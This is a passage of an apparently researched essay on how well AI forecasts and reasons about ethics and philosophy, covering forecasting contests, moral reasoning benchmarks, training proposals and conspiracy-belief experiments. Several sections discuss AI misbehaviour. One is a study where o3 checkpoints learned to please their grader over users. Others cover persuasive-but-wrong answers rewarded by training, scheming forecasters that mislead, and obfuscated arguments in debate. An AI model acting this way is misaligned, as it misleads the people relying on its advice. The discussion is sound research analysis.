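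The contest measures the gap in points based on logarithms rather than squared errors. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines the log score as the natural logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what actually happened. On a yes/no question, the head-to-head score is 100 times the difference between the bots' log score and the Pros'. A score of −20 means that the Pros gave the true outcome a probability about 22% higher than the bots did, for instance 61% instead of 50%. The table shows the bots' average score in each of the six contests and the probability they would have given to the right answer, at that score, on a question where the Pros gave it 50%.

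| Contest | Bot team's score per question | Equivalent when the Pros gave 50% | Statistically significant win for the Pros? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | 44.7% | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | 45.7% | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | 41.9% | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | 40.9% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 49.4% | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 49.9% | No |

The latest figure comes from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). If the bots and the Pros were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points about 94% of the time. The contests don't prove that they are equally good, though. In spring, the 95% confidence interval ran from −4.87 to 2.37, so the bots could have been somewhat worse than the Pros or slightly better. The Pros may also have used AI, since many top forecasters now use it for research.

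The best human forecasters still have an edge over the best single bots. In summer, four of the ten Pros beat every bot, down from nine in spring. Most bots are mediocre; Wilson found that a team of all 274 scored −12.08. A government that bought an AI forecaster without comparing several would probably get much worse forecasts than the headline result suggests.

In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and bots. No AI had won it before, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026). This is weaker evidence than the comparison with the Pros. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, compared such results to exhibition matches, although he works with Preseen and thinks AI is now close to top human performance. Many people who enter the Cup answer only some of the questions, whereas a bot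 can keep answering. In the spring Cup, one of Metaculus's simple bots came 33rd out of 1,130 people, but only 54 of them answered most of the questions, and the bot was also 33rd among those 54.

### Matching superforecasters, or copying the market

ForecastBench, another long-running test, compares AI systems with superforecasters on "dataset" questions, which software generates from series such as share prices and conflict statistics, and "market" questions, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions, which often need judgement about one-off events.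 The evidence for parity is weaker for xAI's and Google DeepMind's systems, which had p-values around 0.15 and may well be a little worse than superforecasters.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* raised two reasonable objections, though Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and so has an interest in the answer. First, the human scores date from 2024, so the institute has to estimate how the same people would have done on newer questions. Second, those superforecasters worked mostly alone and seldom updated their answers, while in their usual work they form teams and revise often. The institute admits that its estimate becomes less reliable over time and planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall.

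The other objection is that an AI system can do well on market questions by copying the price. GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the market prices ForecastBench gave it. Good Judgment describes a Financial Times test on American interest rate decisions in which an AI system matched the market but relied heavily on market data to do so. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked ForecastBench's whole record up to August. Among the forecasters with enough results to judge, 442 did worse than the price they saw, and none beat it convincingly after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. The superforecasters' median didn't beat it either.

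An AI forecaster that needs a market price to copy would be of little use to a government facing a secret or unusual threat. Some important questions have no market; nobody trades, for example, on whether a particular company's new AI system will escape its controls. The Metaculus contests are more relevant to such cases, because the bots had to come close to the Pros without seeing their forecasts.

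### From months to decades

Contest organisers need answers soon, so most of their questions resolve within months. Choices that affect survival can play out over decades, and forecasting habits that work in the short run may fail over that long a period. One example is Metaculus's advice to favour the status quo. If a government has a 1% chance of falling in any month, someone who bets that it will last three months will be right 97% of the time. Its chance of lasting twenty years is only 9%.

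Long-range forecasts can take twenty years to check, which is too long to wait to find out which methods work. In the August 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden proposes testing methods on medium-range questions, which resolve in one to twelve months. AI systems would write thousands of these questions and check the answers themselves. Researchers would tell different systems to reason in different ways, verify that they did, and see which methods produced the best forecasts. People would then use the results to judge forecasts about the distant future.

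Finnveden wants people to be able to understand the lessons. A lesson such as "arguments from analogy usually do badly" might apply to a question about 2050, whereas a 100,000-word prompt that works for reasons nobody can explain might stop working without anyone noticing. He also wants a team of researchers to make an AI forecaster as subtly misleading as they can, then see whether the people it advises notice. If they don't, everyone should assume that a scheming AI could mislead them about long-range questions too. This would be one of the few direct tests for epistemic misalignment.

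The plan depends on methods that work over months also working over decades, and the status quo rule shows that some won't. Researchers could check which ones do if they had capable models trained only on old data. A model trained on nothing written after 1990 could forecast the next thirty years, and researchers could score its answers immediately. Finnveden suggests leaving out the last 3, 30 or even 300 years of data. Forethought's April 2026 essay also recommends such models, as part of what may be the most useful near-term investment in AI forecasting.

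Models trained only on text from before a given date are difficult to build. Websites change old articles, so a page dated 2019 may mention something that happened in 2021. Mistaking a new page for an old one can reveal the answer to a forecasting question, while the opposite mistake only wastes some data. Halawi and colleagues avoided this problem by using only a few websites with reliable dates, which cut their system off from most of the web. For the earliest cutoff dates there may be too little text, and modern models would have to write more of it without revealing later events. Finnveden also suggests training a model on its data in date order, so that developers could save copies at different points in history. Developers would have to commit to this before an expensive training run, and small trials would first have to show that it didn't make the model worse.

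Even a perfect 1990 model would have only one history to learn from. A thousand questions about the following decade are not independent tests, because the collapse of the Soviet Union would affect the answers to hundreds of them. A method could score well on those questions just because it suited the 1990s.

Today's models were trained on text about past events, and telling them to ignore it doesn't work. *AI forecasting in 2026* cites an experiment in which this instruction still left a 52% gap in Brier scores. Search can leak answers too. One system, AIA Forecaster, scored 0.108 on past questions against 0.111 for superforecasters, and its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results. Leaked answers to just 3% of the questions could account for the entire difference between the two scores. Contests about future events avoid this problem, so the Metaculus results deserve more weight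 than earlier claims that AI had overtaken superforecasters.

### Rare disasters

Contests are poor at testing forecasts of very unlikely events. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions, each about a different disaster with a true chance of 1%. One forecaster always says 1% and the other 0.1%. There is a 37% chance that no disaster happens, in which case the second forecaster scores better despite understating every risk tenfold. The expected difference in their Brier scores is only 0.00008, less than a hundredth of the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters. But a tenfold difference in risk would matter a great deal to an official deciding whether to fund a vaccine stockpile.

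Log scores penalize such mistakes more heavily. If a surprise happens after the Pros gave it 10% and the bots gave it 1%, the bots lose 230 points on that question. Averaged over 99 questions, that is 2.3 points per question, about nine times the gap in summer 2026. One such surprise could therefore decide who wins a contest. The scores can't reflect risks below 0.1% at all, because Metaculus doesn't accept yes/no forecasts that low.

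Good average calibration can also hide errors in the areas that matter most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The crowds' forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some very important areas. The same could be true of AI forecasters, especially those that learn from crowd forecasts.

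If a forecast of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to score it. Forecasters could practise on smaller events, such as laboratory leaks or attempts by AI agents to get around their restrictions, which happen often enough to build a track record. Someone would still have to judge how likely a small accident is to become a catastrophe, and there would be no track record for that judgement.

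### Forecasts about AI itself

The track record is discouraging for the danger that worries Finnveden most. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared eighteen months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated AI progress the most. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in combined annual revenue by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Problem, one of seven famous math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in about 2054. OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026.

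AI forecasters have made this error too. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), top human and AI forecasters in the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. One such miss proves little, because one in twenty events rated at 5% should happen. But in nearly all the errors Todd lists, forecasters expected slower progress than occurred. The most trusted forecasters were therefore unlikely to give the early warning that might have changed Amodei's mind sooner.

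Nardo (2026) observes in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that *What 2026 Looks Like*, a well-known scenario from 2021, was mostly right about the technology and mostly wrong about politics, geopolitics and culture. Its author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had taken trends in AI more seriously than most forecasters. Nardo expects politics to shape the future of AI more and more, and extrapolating trends won't predict an election or a treaty. Contest bots get far more practice at politics than at technological revolutions, so they may help most with the political questions that AI specialists find hardest.

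### From an accurate probability to a better decision

A better forecast makes no difference unless it changes what someone does. Suppose an official would order an evacuation if the chance of a flood were above 5%. Contests reward correcting a forecast from 30% to 60% far more than correcting it from 4% to 6%, which would barely affect a Brier score. But the official would evacuate at either 30% or 60%, so only the smaller correction would change the decision and could save lives.

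De Neufville argues that decision-makers can rarely do much with the probability of one outcome, because they also need to know why it's likely and what would make it less likely. The funder Open Philanthropy wanted to help with this as well as with accuracy, so its call for proposals, which closed in February 2026, asked for AI that explains the reasoning behind forecasts and builds forecasting models. AI could also compare twenty versions of a policy in an afternoon. Hardly anyone asks superforecasters to do this, because a team takes weeks and charges thousands of dollars.

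Comparing policies requires conditional forecasts, which estimate what will happen if someone takes a particular action. About a year before Alexander's November essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. Experts at the institute expect gradual improvement but think AI still trails the best superforecasters. The scenario planner in Forethought's sketches answers only conditional questions, so AI's weakness on them matters a great deal for it.

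Even an accurate conditional forecast can point to the wrong policy. Suppose that a government might order a pause in AI development and that a pause always halves the risk of catastrophe.

| | Alarming AI progress | Steady AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this situation | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the government orders a pause | 80% | 10% |
| Risk of catastrophe without a pause | 30% | 1% |
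| Risk of catastrophe with a pause | 15% | 0.5% |

A perfect forecaster would say that the risk is about 10% if the government orders a pause and about 2.5% if it doesn't, because the government mostly pauses when things are already alarming. A minister who overlooks this might conclude that pausing quadruples the danger. To advise the minister properly, the AI has to compare pausing with not pausing in the same situation.

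One remedy is to forecast every combination of the relevant conditions. Ten yes/no conditions make 1,024 combinations, which is too many for a human team but manageable for an AI system. This only works if the forecaster includes the conditions that matter, and nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy that wasn't chosen. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore testing AI on *Freeciv*, a strategy game about building civilisations. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play it many times to measure the decision's effect. Real governments are much less predictable than a computer game, but the test could at least show whether an AI system confuses causes with warning signs.

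A forecast that people trust can also change the event it predicts. Forethought thinks this will become serious only once people trust AI forecasters a great deal, which leaves time to prepare. Suppose the risk of a war is 40% if nobody warns of it, and each percentage point in a published forecast prompts enough diplomacy to cut the risk by half a point. Publishing a forecast of 40% would lower the risk to 20%, making the forecast wrong. Only a forecast of about 27% would match the risk that remained after it was published. A forecaster who cared only about accuracy would therefore publish 27%, even though publishing 40% would do more to prevent war.

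Some events have more than one forecast that would be correct if published. If a trusted AI system forecasts a 2% chance that a bank will collapse, depositors may stay calm and the chance may stay at 2%. If it forecasts 98%, they may rush to withdraw their money and raise the chance to 98%. Both forecasts would be calibrated and have the same expected Brier score of about 0.02, although the second would probably cause the bank to collapse.

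## Tests of AI's philosophical and moral reasoning

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, call a question "conceptual" if nobody has access to the right answer, or to an agreed method for finding it, but people can still make progress on it by arguing. One example is whether it is wrong to delete a digital mind. No event will ever show the answer, whereas a forecast about whether a bank will collapse can eventually be checked against what happens.

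In coding and mathematics, an AI model can attempt a problem thousands of times while software runs the code or checks the proof. Training then strengthens whatever reasoning led to correct answers. Each check costs almost nothing, and a persuasive explanation can't change the result. No such software exists for philosophy, and the outcomes of long-range strategies arrive too late to be much use for training. Developers have to pay people to judge which answers are good, and those people disagree and can be swayed by a persuasive explanation.

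Forethought expects this to matter little at first, because a tool can rely on the general good sense that language models pick up from human writing. It becomes a problem when developers try to make the tool excellent and can't tell whether a change has improved it.

### Whether wisdom will fall behind technology

Wei Dai predicted in 2016 that AI would speed up technology more than moral philosophy. The prediction appears in the comments on Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), a post about AI that learns people's values from their behaviour. Dai expected AI to help first with the activities people understand best mathematically, such as chess, scientific computation and finding proofs. Moral philosophy would be among the last, because people barely understand how they work out their values or how they would recognise a correct answer.

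The first half of the prediction has held up well. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem. There is no comparable result in ethics, though it's hard to say what one would look like.

Dai therefore wants people to understand how philosophy makes progress, a subject called metaphilosophy, before they trust AI to do philosophy. In *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, Dai describes coming to the subject from decision theory, the study of rational choice. Philosophers developed decision theory by doing philosophy, but nobody can say quite what doing philosophy is. Without an account of it, people would struggle to tell an AI that extends human philosophy from one that imitates how philosophers write. Dai reports making little progress alone and asks why virtually nobody else is interested.

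Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped pioneer training from human feedback, was less worried. He replied to Dai in 2016 that philosophical errors would probably do only modest damage over the next "subjective century", meaning the amount of thinking that would normally take a century. He allowed for some exceptions, such as people accepting too much extinction risk to speed up progress, or bargaining badly. But he rejected the idea that humanity had to answer a wide range of philosophical questions before building advanced AI, and he wanted to treat metaphilosophy and the control of AI as separate problems.

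Christiano called this view tentative. It also covers less time than it seems to, because if AI systems think a hundred times as fast as people, a subjective century lasts one calendar year.

MacAskill is more hopeful than Dai about what people could achieve in a short time. He supports a pause when AI reaches roughly human level, but he thinks the first months of delay are the most valuable, and that stretching an intelligence explosion from six months to a year would help at least as much as stretching it from ten years to twenty. He would also train AI on philosophical problems early, so that it can help with them months sooner, and make sure that leaders listen to the results.

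Dai replies that several problems may all need correct answers, in which case later years of delay can be worth more than earlier ones. Dai's example uses the formula 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10). If x is the number of years of delay, the chance of solving one problem is 50% with no delay, and the chance of failure halves every ten years. The chance of solving four such problems is the formula's value raised to the fourth power.

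| Years of delay | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 6% |
| 10 | 75% | 32% |
| 20 | 88% | 59% |
| 30 | 94% | 77% |

With one problem, the second decade adds half as much as the first, but with four it adds slightly more. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether a good future requires several independent answers, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's own model of value as a product of factors. Dai's more basic objection to MacAskill's plan is that people can only judge philosophical progress with their own judgement, and an AI may find it easier to exploit that judgement than to make progress.

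### Rewards for sounding right

Readers can tell immediately that a neat new distinction is satisfying, but not whether it has clarified anything. Forethought considers this the most worrying case of epistemic misalignment, because training AI on answers people find helpful could easily produce persuasive answers instead of true ones.

Suppose graders approve of a model's answers at the following rates.

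| | Plain answer | Persuasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 60% | 85% |
| Wrong | 30% | 75% |

The graders approve of right answers more often than wrong ones, whether the answers are plain or persuasive. But they approve of a persuasive wrong answer more often than a plain right one. Once the model has learned to be persuasive, getting the answer right adds only 10 percentage points of approval, compared with 30 before. If learning to persuade is much easier than learning to find the truth, training will mostly teach persuasion. In coding, a failed test would expose the wrong answers however well the model defended them.

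An AI system could give bad moral advice without seeking power and without anyone intending it to. It could sincerely advise people to give the universe to digital minds that feel nothing, or to ignore the suffering of digital minds that can feel. A system that did seek power would have an extra advantage on such questions, because nobody could check its answers.

Højmark and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found that training by reward can teach models to please whoever grades them. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. The later versions more often did what the grader wanted.

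The result suggests that the problem can grow as training continues, but it doesn't show how released models behave, because that training run included no safety training and the researchers created the conflict deliberately. Grading a program by running it usually tests for what the user wants, which is working code, but a person grading a moral argument may simply want one they agree with.

### Moral dilemmas with a marking scheme

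Moral reasoning can be tested without deciding which answer is right, by marking it like an exam. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 dilemmas. In one, a friend has cooked an unappealing meal to show they care, and the user asks whether to eat it anyway. In another, an AI agent could bend reporting rules to get scarce medicine to sick children.

The researchers recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about two-thirds of them with doctorates, to write 23,018 criteria for good answers. Each criterion has a weight from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (essential). A second expert reviewed each list of criteria. An AI judge then checked which criteria each model's reasoning met.

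The 14 models met an average of 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing conflicting considerations logically. Their overall scores barely correlated with their results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. This is at most weak support for Dai, because with only 14 models, even the highest correlation, 0.22, is compatible with a true value above 0.6.

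The marking scheme mainly rewards coverage, so an answer that mentions twenty relevant points can outscore one that finds the decisive point and explains it well. Small models often outscored larger ones from the same company, perhaps because they wrote out more steps. Experts also wrote essays of about 500 words for 30 of the dilemmas. The essays meant to be good averaged 0.53, where 1 is a perfect score, so a model can fall far short of full marks without reasoning worse than an expert. Good essays for the opposite conclusion averaged 0.55, which suggests that the criteria don't favour one side.

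*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) argues that the test underrates AI. Zhu and Lazar asked models to write the marking schemes, as the experts had done, and the schemes from three leading models covered 84–89% of what the experts had included. They also found that 44% of the experts' criteria broke the benchmark's own rule against tying a criterion to one line of argument. After AI models rewrote those criteria, the average score rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

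The higher scores are hard to interpret because very small models also do well. Llama 3.2 3B, which is small enough to run on a phone, covered 81% of the experts' points when it wrote a marking scheme. Another tiny model, Gemma 3 4B, scored 89.0 on the rewritten test, only about three points below the best score. The test now probably measures whether a model raises the standard points, since it is less plausible that small models reason about ethics nearly as well as large ones. Zhu and Lazar accept that marking schemes can't be used to check whether a recommendation follows from the considerations before it.

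The models also raised more considerations than the experts did. Across 100 dilemmas, Zhu and Lazar counted 2.26 considerations raised only by the models for every one raised only by the experts. Most of this advantage came from advice about how to think, such as separating facts from assumptions. The models and experts were about equal on consequences and harm.

A smaller set of 150 dilemmas tests whether a model can follow a moral theory it has been given. Models averaged 66% when they had to reason like Immanuel Kant, who based morality on duties that bind everyone, and 65% as utilitarians, who maximise total happiness. They averaged 58% on Aristotle's ethics of character and 57% on a theory that derives morality from bargains between self-interested people. An adviser that argues better for some theories than for others could bias a user's reflection without expressing an opinion. *How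 Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test for law, where judges with different views of what law is can reach different verdicts from the same statutes. Tests like these don't measure whether a model could choose a good theory.

### Public ratings, mature language and changes of wording

Members of the public are easily impressed by AI's moral advice. Zhu and Lazar cite an experiment by Danica Dillion and colleagues, in which Americans rated GPT-4o's advice slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than answers from The Ethicist, a New York Times column written by a philosopher.

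This shows that AI can sound at least as wise as an expert to non-experts. It doesn't show that the AI's advice was better, because the raters had no way to check its quality. A company that trained its model on such ratings would be rewarding answers for the impression they make.

Agreement with people is another standard for testing moral reasoning, but it is also flawed. A model that rated every action two points more harshly than people do would correlate perfectly with human opinion and still disagree with it in every case. An AI that agreed perfectly with the Romans would have approved of crucifixion, so even full agreement would prove little about moral reasoning.

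In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) tried to separate reasoning from style. They gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, such as whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of several, and collected more than 600 answers. AI judges sorted the answers into Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Most adults reason at stage 4 or below, where morality largely means following rules and meeting expectations. Reasoning at stages 5 and 6 appeals to abstract principles such as human dignity.

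The judges put 86% of the models' answers in the top two stages, compared with roughly 20% for people. Small models sounded nearly as mature as large ones, and the type of dilemma made little difference. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism", meaning that models have learned to sound like mature moral reasoners without learning to reason that way.

The uniform style is weak evidence for that conclusion. A good philosopher might also appeal to principles in all six cases, and there is no reason to expect an AI to go through the same stages as a child. The mismatches between reasons and choices are stronger evidence. Some models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Scout, justified their answers with lofty principles but chose actions that fitted a lower stage. Across all the models, however, reasons and choices mostly matched.

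Changing a dilemma's wording is a better test, because it can expose bad reasoning even when nobody knows the right answer. Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that most models tended to answer "no". Such a model might answer "no" both to a user who asks whether to report a colleague and to one who asks whether to stay silent, and at least one of those answers must be wrong. When Shaw and colleagues added emotional details that had no bearing on the moral question, models' judgements shifted by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

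Lazar also worked on a study led by Daniel Kilov, which found that models did at least as well as ordinary people when a scenario presented the relevant facts plainly. When the researchers mixed those facts with irrelevant details, several models did worse than people. Real users rarely know which details matter, so the second result is probably a better guide to how a model would perform as a moral adviser.

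Models are steadier in how they rank values. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test by Wu and colleagues with 3,302 dilemmas that became more serious over five stages. As the stakes rose, the models' preferences changed in strength, but the models mostly ranked values in the same order. This is reasonable behaviour, but it doesn't show that the ranking is sound, since a model that always put loyalty above human life would also pass.

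### Judging philosophical arguments

Cooper and colleagues built a test on the observation that experts who disagree about free will can often agree that a particular argument about it is bad. They collected 951 critiques of short philosophical and political texts and rated each one on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much it weakened its target. Models then rated the same critiques.

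One text tries to derive a moral conclusion from plain facts: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, and therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. A critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Claude Opus 4 rated this critique excellent, scoring it 0.9 out of 1, while three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.05. The critique is mistaken because the first premise only reports what someone believes, which is a plain fact. The second premise implicitly makes the moral claim, since "all her beliefs" includes her moral beliefs.

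The model's mistake is easy to miss because its explanation was fluent and used the right vocabulary. It might have earned full marks under a marking scheme that gave credit for mentioning the gap between facts and values.

GPT-5, the best model tested, ranked critiques of the same text with less than half the error of random guessing, when larger errors were given more weight. It still did noticeably worse than the experts. On 209 critiques, GPT-5's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.208, compared with 0.139 for Oesterheld's, on a measure that combines the separate scores. Newer models have probably narrowed the gap.

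Newer and larger models generally judged arguments better, which counts against the idea that philosophical skill doesn't improve as other abilities do. But extra reasoning time hardly helped. When Cooper and colleagues compared ten models with and without it, it slightly improved the rankings of six, worsened those of three and made no difference to one. They suspect that developers mostly train this kind of reasoning on mathematics and code, and that it doesn't carry over to philosophy. If so, Dai was right about the methods that have driven much of AI's recent progress.

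This test comes closer than the others to measuring good reasoning, though what it measures is agreement with a few experts. Up to six experts rated a sample of 52 critiques separately, then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours, after which only three large disagreements remained. In one case, raters who held opposite views about a critique's conclusion still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. But the raters moved in similar intellectual circles, and a different group might have given different scores. A model could also do well by recognising style, since the long critiques the researchers wrote themselves were nearly always strong.

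### Proposals for training wise AI

In 2024, Cotton-Barratt helped launch an essay competition on how developers might do better. It drew 90 entries, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy*, which also includes the judges' criticisms.

Rudolf Laine won the top prize for arguing that much of wisdom is stored experience. A person can solve a problem by searching for a solution on the spot or by applying lessons from past attempts, as an arrow-maker does when following a design that generations have refined. Laine expects stored experience to matter less when AI makes the world change faster, and suggests using AI to simulate unfamiliar situations. David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, objected that copying ancestors is wise only if one has good reason to think their methods work, since some customs survive because they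 spread easily, whether or not they help anyone.

Oscar Delaney, a runner-up, questioned whether AI should be wise. People tend to call advice wise when it rests on intuitions that are hard to justify, so they have to take it on trust. Delaney would rather have AI that reasons carefully and shows its steps. If training can produce persuasive errors, Delaney's objection is a strong one against any system whose insights nobody can check.

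Thane Ruthenis tried to define philosophy and wisdom more exactly, describing philosophy as finding new ways to divide the world into parts that people can study separately, and wisdom as a set of higher-level rules for predicting where one's ordinary rules of thumb will lead. A precise definition would give developers something to train for. But Manley pointed out that theoretical physicists also look for new ways to divide up the world, and that philosophers do much else. An AI could therefore satisfy the definition perfectly and still be bad at ethics.

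Chris Leong compared four approaches: imitating people whom the developers consider wise, training on demonstrations and feedback, building a system from a theory of wisdom, and showing decision-makers many wise sayings in case some help. Leong preferred imitation. The judge Linh Chi Nguyen found the comparison useful but wasn't convinced that imitation was best. Imitation avoids directly rewarding persuasive answers, but someone has to choose the wise people, and nobody has governed a society of digital minds, so an AI would have no one to imitate in that task.

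Gabriel Recchia made the most practical proposal, to build datasets for skills such as finding errors, breaking up large tasks and spotting misleading statements. Many such exercises have right answers, so they partly avoid the ground-truth problem. Nguyen replied that the essay hadn't shown that more data would help with wisdom in particular.

Cooper and colleagues made 1,458 ratings of critiques. A short example took 5 to 15 minutes, so the whole set would have taken roughly 120 to 360 hours even if every example had been short. Software can check far more than 1,458 programs in an afternoon. One person supplied about two-thirds of the ratings, so an AI trained on them might learn that person's taste along with the rules of good argument.

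Rio Popper and Clem von Stengel proposed training AI to better combine premises that it learned in different contexts, as philosophers often do. Nguyen liked the approach but guessed that it would advance dangerous abilities more than it would help philosophy.

### Debate, self-play and AI judges

Debate is a way to get more out of each hour of human judgement. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person decides who won. Proponents hope that exposing a false claim is easier than defending it, which would usually give the honest side the advantage.

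But a dishonest debater can build an argument of a hundred plausible steps, one of which is flawed. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong but be unable to find the flaw. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and Cooper and colleagues think it's at least as serious in philosophy as elsewhere. Their rating for clarity is partly meant to penalise such arguments. In philosophy, there may also be no honest side in the sense that debate requires, because neither debater knows the answer.

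Forethought suggests looking for a form of self-play for philosophy, in which an AI improves by competing against itself. Self-play works in chess because the rules determine who won. A philosophical version would need another way to decide the winner. If another AI decided, both players would learn to produce whatever that AI rated highly.

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, Bentham's Bulldog proposes an "escalating ladder" of judges. Human philosophers would grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever conclusions they reached. The best systems would then grade the next generation, and so on. The plan relies on the fact that people can often recognise better philosophy than they could write.

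However, if each generation of AI judges is slightly biased toward eloquence, the next will learn to exploit that bias and may pass on a stronger one. Forethought raises the same problem for any method that uses AI to judge AI, and doesn't yet know how to make such errors shrink instead of grow. Bentham's Bulldog recommends training several systems separately and trusting the answers they agree on. That would catch random mistakes, but systems trained on the same human writing could share its prejudices.

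Despite these doubts, Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. One reason is that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them only for survival and reproduction. Another is that philosophy needs few physical experiments, so AI could make progress quickly once it had a sound method.

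### Methods that work where answers exist

An AI that could tell how reliable its answers were could do less harm even if it was no better at philosophy. This skill is part of metacognition, or thinking about one's own thinking. Developers can train it on factual questions by rewarding a model when its confidence matches its accuracy. On moral questions, they could train the model to predict how a panel of experts would rate an argument, but that would calibrate it to the experts' opinions, which might all be wrong. A model that expresses uncertainty isn't necessarily well calibrated either. In the comparison by Zhu and Lazar, models raised nearly three times as many unique points about uncertainty as the experts did, but models still make bad judgements confidently, as Claude Opus 4 did about Aunt Dahlia. Better metacognition would also make AI more capable in general.

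Bentham's Bulldog describes a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that would apply the same idea to whole styles of reasoning. Developers would train many advanced systems to reason in different ways. For example, some might give more weight to intuitions about particular cases, and others to the simplicity of a theory. The developers would then put the philosophical questions to the systems that did best in mathematics, science and forecasting. Finnveden similarly proposes testing forecasting methods on short-range questions before using them on long-range ones.

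A great advantage of this plan is that a system can't win the first round by being eloquent. The plan should also eliminate habits that cause errors in every subject, such as ignoring the scale of a problem. But a forecast for 2050 at least concerns the same world as a forecast for next month, whereas ethics may depend on starting points that no experiment can test. Suppose one system believes that only happiness matters, and another believes that people should keep their promises even when breaking them would make everyone happier. Both could predict eclipses and elections equally well, so the contest wouldn't favor either system.

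## Experiments on individuals: when AI improves or weakens judgement

Even an AI adviser that reasons well does no good if people ignore it when it is right and believe it when it is wrong. To learn how AI affects people's judgement, researchers randomly assign some volunteers to use a chatbot and others to use a different chatbot or none. Most of these experiments use questions with known answers, so researchers can tell whether people's beliefs became more accurate or merely changed.

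### Talking people out of false beliefs

Psychologists have often assumed that facts can't shift belief in conspiracy theories, because believers want the theories to be true. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested this on 2,190 believers. Each participant described a theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against those reasons. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. Apart from the classroom trials, most of the other experiments in this section measured people right after they used the AI.

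*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) describes two further experiments with 2,193 Americans. In the second, which used GPT-5.2, participants began about 80% confident in their theory. Their confidence fell by 14.6 percentage points after a conversation about it, but by only 1.4 points in a control group that discussed something unrelated. Most people who began above 50% still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly, while 23% finished below 50%, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

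In the first experiment, the researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time to find out what made it work.

| Version of the conversation | Fall in belief (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Original | 10.9 |
| AI informs instead of persuading | 11.6 |
| AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants think they are in a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
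| AI persuades without facts or arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last version was clearly weaker. Without facts, GPT-4 relied on stories, analogies and emotional appeals, such as asking people to think about the victims of 9/11. The other features may still matter a little, because the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the original effect.

In the second experiment, one message tailored to the participant's reasons had about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue. A claim checker that wrote a single good reply might therefore have much of the effect of an adviser that talks with its users.

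Trust in the machine explains only part of the effect, since people with fairly low trust in AI still moved by about 11 points. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar experiment on 955 people, in which those who thought they were talking to a human expert changed their minds about as much. Members of the team have also used the method on beliefs closely tied to identity, in *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* and in *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues), which is about election denial.

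All these studies share authors, so a replication by an unconnected group would be especially valuable. The participants were online volunteers who finished the conversation, whereas a committed believer at home could leave partway through. In every study, the researchers told the AI to argue against the conspiracy theory. Participants had no time to check the AI's facts, so false claims could have persuaded them too.

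### Good advisers and bad ones

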